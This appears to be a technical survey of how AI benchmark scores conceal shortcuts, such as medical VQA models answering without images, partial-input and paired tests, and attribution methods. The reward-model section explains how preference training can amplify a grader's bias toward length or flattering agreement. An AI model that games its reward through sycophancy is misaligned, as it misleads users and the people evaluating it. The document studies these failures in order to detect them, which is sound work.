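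Developers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that a model uses clues in the text more fully when it behaves as if there were an image, though they did not examine the mechanism. The instruction to guess might instead just reduce the model's effort. In either case, this common check misses some questions that a model can answer without the image.

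The most extreme result came from Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it outperformed all the frontier multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is weak evidence of medical skill, because the model had trained on ReXVQA questions and could learn their regularities. But it shows that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray.

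The researchers propose removing every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark in the table. Many of those questions would be removed even if the text contained no clues, because when three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions.

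The cleaned benchmark is also not a fair sample of the questions that need an image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is below chance, even when given the images. Removing questions whose text suggests the right answer leaves a larger share whose text suggests a wrong one. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

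### Stress tests on medical questions

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, changed the questions in several other ways in *The Illusion of Readiness*. The questions came from picture quizzes for doctors in two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each quiz combines a short case description with one or more images.

They first removed the images, then repeated this with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had agreed were impossible to answer from the text. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

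| Model | JAMA: with → without images | NEJM: with → without | 175 NEJM questions that need the image: with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

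The small drops on JAMA reflect the quiz more than the models, since clinicians who rated the benchmarks found that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text. The results in the last column are harder to explain, because four of the models scored far above chance on questions that supposedly contained no clue. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised some questions from the web, or had learned which diagnoses tend to be right in such quizzes.

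GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer. Declining is arguably the right response when the image is missing, but it counts as an error in the accuracy score, so the most cautious model scores lowest.

The next tests changed the answer options of the same 175 questions. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that models rely on the answer's position. The evidence is weak, because the drop was only ten questions and o4-mini's score did not change. With images, GPT-5 got eight more questions right after the shuffle, which the researchers attribute partly to chance.

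Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. When all four came from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, which is chance level, so the original wrong options must have helped it to guess. With the image, the new options raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because a picture makes it easy to rule out an unrelated disease. With these options, the image added 71 points to GPT-5's accuracy, so the model was clearly using it.

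For 40 other questions, the researchers kept the text and replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on learned associations between pictures and answers instead of interpreting the images, though they acknowledge that the new images may be harder.

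The same figures are also evidence that GPT-5 does not ignore images. It must have been right both before and after the swap on at least 83.3 + 51.7 − 100 = 35% of the questions, which required it to change its answer to match the new picture. A model that ignored images would have given the same answer both times.

Finally, the researchers read the models' explanations. Some right answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image. In other cases, a model misread the image and then argued convincingly from that mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. The paper gives no counts for each kind of faulty explanation, so it shows only that a sensible explanation does not prove that the model used the image.

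### Clues in the options, the question and the image

Removing an image shows that a question contains other clues but does not identify them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tried to separate these clues using 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. They gave 13 versions of openly available models different parts of each question and obtained the following average results.

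| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

A program that they trained to guess from the options did better still on some benchmarks. It scored 51.7% on JAMA, where random guessing would score 25.0%. (It also knew which benchmark each question came from.)

Wang and colleagues tested whether models use particular clues by removing them without changing the medical content. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When they rewrote the options to be similar in length and detail, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. It fell by 3.5 points when they reworded wrong options that contained giveaways such as "always" or "never", and by 4.8 points when they removed a difference in how the options described places, directions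 or ranges.

In the questions about length, models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. If the rewritten questions had simply been harder, the extra errors should have spread over all the wrong options. This supports the researchers' explanation, although the new wording may also have made those options more medically plausible.

Medical images can contain clues to the answer, such as an arrow pointing at the abnormality. Wang and colleagues edited such marks out of 200 images. Three of the models they tested then lost between 3.2 and 3.8 points of accuracy. Some others often mentioned the marks in their reasoning but lost little accuracy without them, so a model can mention a clue without depending on it.

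The researchers also assembled MedQA-MM, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with fewer of these clues. Accuracy was 26.6% with everything provided, 12.3% with only the options and 5.2% without the image. The last figure is far below chance, so the selection probably favours questions whose wording misleads models, as with the cleaned MicroVQA. In a sample of 70 errors, 29 were mainly due to a faulty question or faulty data, so a low score cannot be attributed entirely to poor image understanding.

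### Whether a blind answer means that a model ignores images

On some benchmarks, models do need the image. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images and their questions from 21 public datasets, including charts, printed text and everyday scenes. Six small open models answered 40% to 69% of the questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. Even with the image, the models did worse on new questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the images alone than on the original questions.

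The contrast with the medical benchmarks is probably due in part to the subject, since general knowledge helps with a diagnosis but not with reading the third bar of a chart. Differences between the models may also contribute. Some small models may decline to answer without an image, as GPT-4o did, and a refusal lowers the score even when the text contains clues. In the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues examined, the gain from the image ranged from 1 to 77 points, so a result from one area is weak evidence about another.

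Another objection is that using prior knowledge can be legitimate. Doctors read the patient's history before they look at a scan, and the same scan can justify different diagnoses in a child and in a lifelong smoker. Wang and colleagues accept this and judge each clue by the question it appears in. A chest tube, for instance, may be what the question asks about. The length of an answer option is not a legitimate clue, because doctors don't have answer options when they diagnose real patients. But even legitimate knowledge can make a score misleading. A hospital that wants a second opinion on X-rays gains little from a model that works out its answer from the history, which the doctor has already read.

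The most important reply is that testing a model without the image does not show what it does when it has the image. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the image and 60 without it. It may still use the image for all 80, because the text and the image lead to the same answer on 60 of them. The image's measured contribution is smaller when the text already provides more information. Wang and colleagues found that adding the image raised accuracy by 8.7 points when the model had both the question and the options, but by 14.1 points when it had only the options.

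Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested this reply directly on nine open models. They asked 1,000 questions about ordinary photographs, first with the photograph and then with a black rectangle in its place. They recorded whether each model still answered when shown the black rectangle. They also measured how much the swap changed the probabilities the model assigned to its next words, which shows whether its output depended on the photograph.

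Models with similar accuracy behaved very differently.

| Model | Accuracy with the photograph | Answered despite a black image |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% |

Across all nine models, 47% of the black images got an answer. In about 60% of those cases the model's output did depend on the photograph when there was one, so it was not ignoring images. The exact share is uncertain, because it varies from about a third to three quarters with the threshold for what counts as dependence. (Earlier versions of the paper had reported a much higher rate of such cases because they counted many explicit refusals as invented answers. The current version corrects this.)

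A more direct test is to change the relevant part of an image and see whether the answer changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an audit that covers the relevant region of an X-ray, among other changes. Text-only models were about as accurate as multimodal ones, but only models that used the image performed as well as radiologists. Good medical models may therefore use the image, but a developer cannot infer from accuracy alone that a model does so.

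### Reward models

Similar faults can arise when people's preferences replace right answers as labels. Most requests to a language model, such as "explain inflation to a child", have no single right answer. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Its usual loss for a pair is

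−ln σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. Developers measure accuracy as the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as people did.

Preference labels record which of two answers people preferred but not why. Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 800 of 1,000 held-out pairs, because careful answers tend to contain more detail. A reward model that only counts words would then be 80% accurate, and so would one that judges the content and gets 800 pairs right.

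| Reward model | Preferred answer is longer (800 pairs) | Preferred answer is shorter (200 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts words | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Judges content | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Formatting can work in the same way if good answers contain more headings and lists. So can agreement with the user. If most users who state an opinion are right, an answer that agrees with them is usually better, and the reward model can learn to favour agreement. It then fails mostly when users are wrong. Scoring those cases separately would reveal this if people preferred the correct answer in them. If they preferred to be told they were right, the labels themselves are biased, like the medical costs in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, and favouring flattery raises the reward model's score.

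The fault spreads when developers use the reward model to train a language model. They usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of this training gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the original model) × e^(r/β).

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a long or a short answer of the same quality, and the reward model scores the long one 1 point higher. This is a mild bias, since a 1-point gap corresponds to a predicted preference of only σ(1), or 73%. But the trained model writes the long answer 88% of the time with β = 0.5, and 98% of the time with β = 0.25. Training has made the higher-scoring style more common. The model needs no beliefs about what its grader wants, unlike the reward-seeking models that Højmark and colleagues looked for.

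The reward model's accuracy on the original pairs does not change during this training. The pairs predate it, so they include few of the very long or very agreeable answers the language model now produces.

Hong and Quan used preference training to try to stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from answering questions about black images, but it made the problem worse. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In each of 3,087 pairs, the preferred answer was one the model had given with the photograph, and the rejected answer was one it had given with a black image. After training, the model answered 99.7% of the questions with black images, up from 45.8%. Its ordinary accuracy fell by only one point, so the usual score would have shown little sign of the problem.

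Hong and Quan conclude that the model memorised the preferred text instead of learning to check the image. Their labelling error may have contributed. They chose the training pairs with the faulty rule from the earlier versions of the paper, and in the main experiment about 65% of the cases the rule selected for the same model were actually refusals. If the training pairs were similar, most of the rejected answers were refusals, so the training taught the model not to refuse.

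Ahmed and colleagues had more success with examples in which only the image varied. They paired each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained models to decline to answer unless the image was right. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of unsupported answers to black or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. General refusal training did not have this effect. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The trained models also sometimes declined when the image was right, at rates that ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs of a single model.

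## Tests that reveal what a score hides

Testing a vision-language model without the images takes little more work than running the benchmark a second time. Other tests need records of where the data came from, edited copies of the test cases, or a search for groups that nobody has named. It makes sense to start with the easiest tests, because they can show that a benchmark is unsuitable before anyone does the harder ones.

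### Trivial baselines

The simplest test needs only the labels. The developer scores a program that ignores its input, for example one that always gives the most common answer. A model that scores close to this baseline may have learned nothing useful.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a test of 29 language models. A very small one, Qwen3:0.6B, scored 54.8% by answering "yes" nearly every time. It was right in 99.7% and 87.8% of cases in the two categories where "yes" is correct, but in 3.0% and 16.0% in the other two. On a stricter score that a model cannot raise by favouring one answer, only 9 of the 29 models beat the random baseline of 50%, none by more than about 18 points.

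A trivial baseline ignores its input, so it cannot show whether that input contains a shortcut. A model can therefore beat every such baseline and still rely on a shortcut.

### Partial-input tests

A partial-input test withholds the evidence the task is supposed to need. A developer can train a new model on what remains, as Gururangan and colleagues did with hypotheses, to measure how much the remaining input reveals about the labels in that dataset. Alternatively, the developer can give the partial input to the finished model to measure how well that model already predicts the labels from it. In both cases, a score well above chance is a warning sign that the labels can be predicted without the withheld evidence.

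To compare such scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, calculate the percentage of a model's above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (s_partial − c)/(s_full − c),

where s is the accuracy and c the accuracy from guessing. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and had an R of 72 after they deleted every noun from the sentences. MultiNLI has three labels, so c is 33.3%, and RoBERTa was still right on about 72.5% of the pairs.

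They ran the same test on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, which leaves less room for the usual clues.

| Model | R without nouns, MultiNLI | R without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 |

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept almost as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. But it answered only 400 items per task, and its figures are not corrected for a bias towards one answer. Such a correction can be large. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs, and correcting for this raised its R from 22 to 49. A low partial-input score can therefore hide clues that the model can still use.

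Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found evidence against another explanation, that the models remembered MultiNLI from pretraining. They searched a public collection of pretraining data and found the premises of only 21% of MultiNLI's items, compared with 72% of those in ANLI's first round. They also assembled 368 new sentence pairs that no model could have seen. All eight language models kept more of their performance on new pairs in MultiNLI's style than on those written without its best-known clues.

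*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) argues that a high partial-input score does not always reveal a flaw. The researchers gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a test of school science. The researchers then read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote. Some relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. When they guessed the question, their guess matched the original in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly.

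The questions were partly meant to test these skills, although Balepur and colleagues treat the explanations only as soft evidence of how the models chose. Even so, if a model can answer from the options alone, its right answer is poor evidence that it understood the question. Rewriting the options can help. In one question about exothermic reactions, the right option was a car engine and all the others belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini 2.5 Pro could no longer pick the right option without the question.

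Partial-input tests miss shortcuts that depend on the whole input. If a model predicts entailment whenever two sentences share many words, testing it on only one of them will not reveal this.

### Splits by source, site, time or topic

To test on a different source, a developer needs a record of where each case came from. The developer trains on all sources except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every source, so five hospitals require five training runs. A clear drop from the score on a random split is the warning sign.

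The right data to hold out depends on what may change in use. Steinmann and colleagues describe sheet-metal manufacturing models that predicted product quality from the production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. To expose this shortcut, developers would have to hold out a range of speeds. With the wrong choice, developers can miss the fault. On the ISOT corpus, splitting the data by date hardly changed the scores, but splitting it by topic did.

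A drop may also mean that the new cases are harder. A reference model can help separate the two explanations. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect tumours in Camelyon17 images selected so that the hospital predicted the label 97% of the time. The accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of label and hospital was 40 points for a ResNet, compared with 28 for a reference ResNet trained on nearly balanced data. The link between hospital and label therefore seems to account for only about 12 of the 40 points. For a vision transformer, the gaps were 32 and 11 points, so the link accounted for most of the gap. This control requires enough data to build a balanced training set.

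### Paired inputs and the flip rate

A paired test uses two versions of each case that differ in one feature. If that feature should not affect the answer, the measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the model's prediction changes:

flip rate = (number of pairs with f(x) ≠ f(x′))/(number of pairs),

where x is the original case and x′ the edited one.

Suppose a developer edits only the backgrounds of 1,000 bird photographs, and a two-class model's prediction changes for 120 of them. The flip rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 14%. Since the bird stays the same, one of the two predictions for each of those 120 photographs must be wrong. The model therefore makes at least 120 errors in 2,000 predictions, so its accuracy across both versions cannot exceed 94%. But its accuracy could be the same on the edited photographs as on the originals, if the edits corrected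 60 predictions and made 60 others wrong.

The direction of the flips also helps identify their cause. If the edits replace land with water and 100 of the 120 flips go from "landbird" to "waterbird", the model is probably relying on the water. Random instability would give about 60 flips in each direction.

An edit can also change a prediction just by disturbing the picture. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports this problem in PEEL, a method for finding several shortcuts in image classifiers. The test originally compared each edit with simple pixel changes that should not matter, and it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. Using placebos as the comparison reduced the false alarms to 0 of 30 and left all the first-round findings unchanged. However, Alavi introduced this comparison only after seeing the results, and a test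 that gives false alarms 10% of the time would still give none in 30 placebos about 4% of the time.

Flip rates can miss shortcuts when several of them support the same answer. Suppose a model adds up the evidence for the right answer, with 1 point from the core feature and 2 points from each of three shortcuts, and predicts correctly when the total is positive. The total starts at 7. Reversing one shortcut lowers it to 3, so the prediction doesn't flip. Reversing all three lowers it to −5, which makes the prediction wrong. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight such shortcuts, and a flip-rate test found none in three of five runs. Measuring how far each edit moved the network's output score revealed all eight. Developers who can see a model's scores should record these changes as well as the flips.

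Paired testing takes less work when software generates the edits, but many of the edits fail. In Alavi's experiments, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. If 40% of edits work and the rest have no effect, a measured flip rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of 30%.

### HANS, contrast sets and CheckList

In 2019 and 2020, language researchers built several influential tests from controlled changes of this kind. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced HANS in 2019 to expose models that infer entailment from shared words. It targets three faulty rules:

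- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any sentence made from its words. ("The judge was thanked by the lawyer" would entail "The judge thanked the lawyer".)
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. ("The nurse behind the driver slept" would entail "The driver slept".)
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete clause within it. ("If the train leaves, the guard waves" would entail "The train leaves".)

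Half of the HANS examples are true entailments, so a model that follows these rules everywhere scores 50%. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured 52.4% for BERT in *UNMASK*, although BERT labels more than 80% of MultiNLI's own test pairs correctly. RoBERTa, which has the same design but more pretraining, scored 74.5%. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) still used HANS to look for this weakness in Llama-2-7B, a newer language model. A model with a good HANS score doesn't rely heavily on these three rules, but it may rely on others.

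Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in 2020. People who know a dataset well make small changes to its test examples, usually so that the right answer changes, as when "never dull" becomes "often dull" in a film review. If the right answer changes but the model's prediction doesn't, that is a warning sign. The usual measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. A model that is right on 90% of the originals and 80% of the changed versions could have a consistency anywhere from 70% to 80%. *Humanity's First Exam* uses families of questions to apply a similar measure to current models, and it also found consistency well below accuracy on single tries. Contrast sets take a lot of work to make because people have to write and check each change.

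CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, reduces this effort by using templates to generate many cases. It borrows from software testing and tests models on simple cases any competent model should get right, changes to the input that should not affect the answer, and changes that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, replacing one person's name with another in a complaint should not change the predicted sentiment, and adding "I hated it" should not make the prediction more positive.

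Rewording a question is a similar test for newer models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most language models, including the best of the time, changed some of their answers when benchmark questions were paraphrased. Some of the most consistent models had low accuracy. A program that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, so consistency is only a useful measure alongside accuracy.

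### Automatic discovery of failing groups

Algorithms can also search for groups on which a model fails, without anyone naming the groups first. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works in three steps.

1. **Embed.** A pretrained model such as CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures have similar embeddings. It does the same for phrases, and places a phrase close to the pictures it describes.
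2. **Slice.** The algorithm assumes that each case belongs to one of several hidden groups, or slices. It fits the groups by making the observed data as probable as possible, where the probability of a case with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ is the sum over all slices S of P(S) × P(z | S) × P(y | S)^γ × P(ŷ | S)^γ. A larger γ favours groups that share the same kind of error, and a smaller one favours groups that look alike.
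3. **Describe.** For each group, the algorithm averages the embeddings and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they created from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, a model was known to fail on a particular group. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the group in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model failed. When a spurious correlation caused the failure, simply sorting the examples by label and prediction worked better than Domino's second step.

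All 1,235 cases contained a failing group, so the 36% doesn't measure how often Domino would wrongly flag a sound model. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of security, and that developers still need ordinary tests on representative data.

**UNMASK.** A model can make many errors on a group without using the feature that the group's members share. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method for text classifiers, therefore adds a causal check. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that tests whether a text contains it. For MultiNLI, it proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172, and statistical tests and a ranking reduced these to 10.

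Next, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If removing the pattern clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier uses. This test confirmed 9 of the 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

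| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in the label's probability, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
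| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

The result in the last row may be unreliable because the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which may have left too few examples. Ravuru and Srivastava take this row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model, but its drop was larger than the one in the row before it, which UNMASK confirmed for BERT.

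As a control, they applied the method to sentiment classifiers, where they expected none of the patterns it found to be shortcuts. It confirmed none of the 13 patterns as shortcuts. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a method with a 20% false-alarm rate would also confirm none about 5% of the time. In an audit, only 94 of the 100 edits checked preserved the right label. Removing one pattern can also remove others, so the measured drop may overstate that pattern's effect.

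For toxic comments in CivilComments, UNMASK found patterns that covered six of eight labelled demographic identities without using those labels, but it missed "male" and "female". The pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The causal check can confirm that a classifier uses a feature, but a person must decide whether it should.

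**Several shortcuts in images.** An extension of PEEL finds possible shortcuts itself. A vision-language model describes images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and images that it classifies correctly with confidence. Differences between the descriptions become candidates for paired tests. The method identified the known shortcuts in four of five datasets under a lenient keyword rule that Alavi had set in advance. Under a strict rule it did so in two, and most of the misses were due to plural forms.

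Achara and colleagues look for several visual patterns linked to one known attribute, such as sex or hospital. They group images using attribution maps, which mark the regions that influenced a model's output. They then estimate each group's error rate on half of the test images and use these rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network, compared with about 20% for a random selection of the same size. When they retrained the models, only 26% to 53% of the selected images were selected again. Two random selections would overlap by 20%, so at the low end the selection is barely more reproducible than chance.

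### What the tests can still miss

A paired test can only check for a problem that a person or program has already suggested. Searching across groups can reveal problems without such a suggestion, but the more groups the search covers, the more of them will appear to fail by chance.

Ravuru and Srivastava faced the same problem, because 172 patterns and three labels make 516 possible associations. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about 26 false positives even if none of the associations were real. They used a stricter procedure that limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, then repeated the tests on examples they had set aside. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly checked the subsets that OODSelect found on models they had not used in the search. Such checks guard against chance results, but not against a flaw that runs through the whole dataset.

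A single external site may also share the flaw, as when patients' positions differed in the same way in both COVID-19 datasets. If a shortcut works at 80% of hospitals, testing at one randomly chosen hospital would expose it 20% of the time, while testing at five would expose it 67% of the time.

Stopping a model from using one shortcut can make another more harmful, so developers need to repeat the tests after every fix. Alavi trained a network on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Its average accuracy was 98.9%, but its worst-group accuracy was 66.5%. Training it to ignore the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%. But on pictures where only the background was misleading, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2%, because the network had been using the watermark to classify them correctly.

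Alavi also cites a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will stay reliable. Developers therefore need information from outside the training set, such as data from a new site, an edited picture or knowledge of the subject.

### What to report beside the average

A useful report gives the results for each group with confidence intervals, as well as a partial-input baseline and the score on a shifted test set. The example below is for an imaginary model that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Some of the photographs show a ruler.

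| Test | Result | 95% interval | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "benign" | 70% accuracy | 68–72% | 2,000 |
| Age and sex only, without the photograph | 78% accuracy | 76–80% | 2,000 |
| Full input, random split | 92% accuracy | 91–93% | 2,000 |
| Worst group: malignant lesions without a ruler | 68% accuracy | 59–77% | 100 |
| Hospital that supplied no training data | 84% accuracy | 81–87% | 500 |
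| Ruler edited out | 12% flip rate | 10–14% | 1,000 pairs |
| Placebo: patch of bare skin edited | 3% flip rate | 2–4% | 1,000 pairs |

The baselines show that the photograph adds 14 points to the score achievable from age and sex alone, whereas a reader given only the 92% might compare the model with a coin toss. The worst group's score and the flip rates suggest that the model partly relies on the ruler, and the placebo indicates that the editing itself explains only about a quarter of the flips. The report should also state how many groups the developers examined and whether they chose them before seeing the results, because a low score in the worst of four planned groups is much stronger evidence of a fault than a low score in the worst of 500 groups found by a search.

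## Explanations and inspection of a model's internals

Somebody has to suspect that a model relies on the ruler in a photograph before a developer can test this by editing the ruler out. Explanation methods could help raise such suspicions, because they trace a prediction back to the parts of the input that produced it, and a developer can look at the result without already suspecting a particular feature. Other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next.

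### How an attribution map scores an input

An attribution map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of a picture, by its contribution to the prediction. A heatmap shows these scores as colours over the picture.

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. If a model outputs 2x₁ + 5x₂, the gradient is (2, 5) for every input. For an input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, the second feature gets the higher score even though the first produced the whole output. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects this and gives scores of 6 and 0.

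Gradients also mislead when a feature's effect has levelled off. Suppose the output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 4 the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the entire output. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline x̄, such as a black picture, to the actual input:

score = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ f′(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

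With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first quarter of the path and 0 along the rest, so the score is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. If neuron j has relevance R_j, and neuron i supplied the amount z_ij of its input, then neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j.

Suppose a model's score for "horse" is 10, with 8 from one neuron and 2 from another. If three quarters of the first neuron's input came from a tag in the corner and the rest from the horse, the tag receives 6 and the horse 2. If the second neuron responded only to the horse, the horse receives another 2, which brings its total to 4 and keeps the overall sum at 10.

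### A horse classifier that looked for a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of a picture. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector model's often highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this before.

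The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

Reading heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into clusters. It shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, links similar ones, and groups them so that there are many links within each cluster and few between clusters. If the heatmaps formed four completely separate clusters, a matrix derived from the links would have exactly four eigenvalues of zero. A large jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue therefore suggests four clusters.

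SpRAy found four clusters of heatmaps for the Fisher vector model's horse pictures. The heatmaps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. Heatmaps in the other two highlighted the source tag, with one cluster for portrait pictures and one for landscape pictures. A person still had to look at the clusters and decide which reflected a legitimate way to recognise horses.

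SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

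### The same fault in models trained without labels

Many developers now build a small classifier on the output of a model that somebody else trained without task labels, for example by matching pictures to their captions. The classifier can inherit any shortcut the model learned. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

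One experiment used PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions. The researchers added a classifier for COVID-19, with X-rays from NIH as negatives and a smaller public collection that supplied both positives and negatives. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It got every NIH X-ray right, but it raised false alarms for 40% of the negatives from the smaller collection. (There were only 25 of these in the test set, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.)

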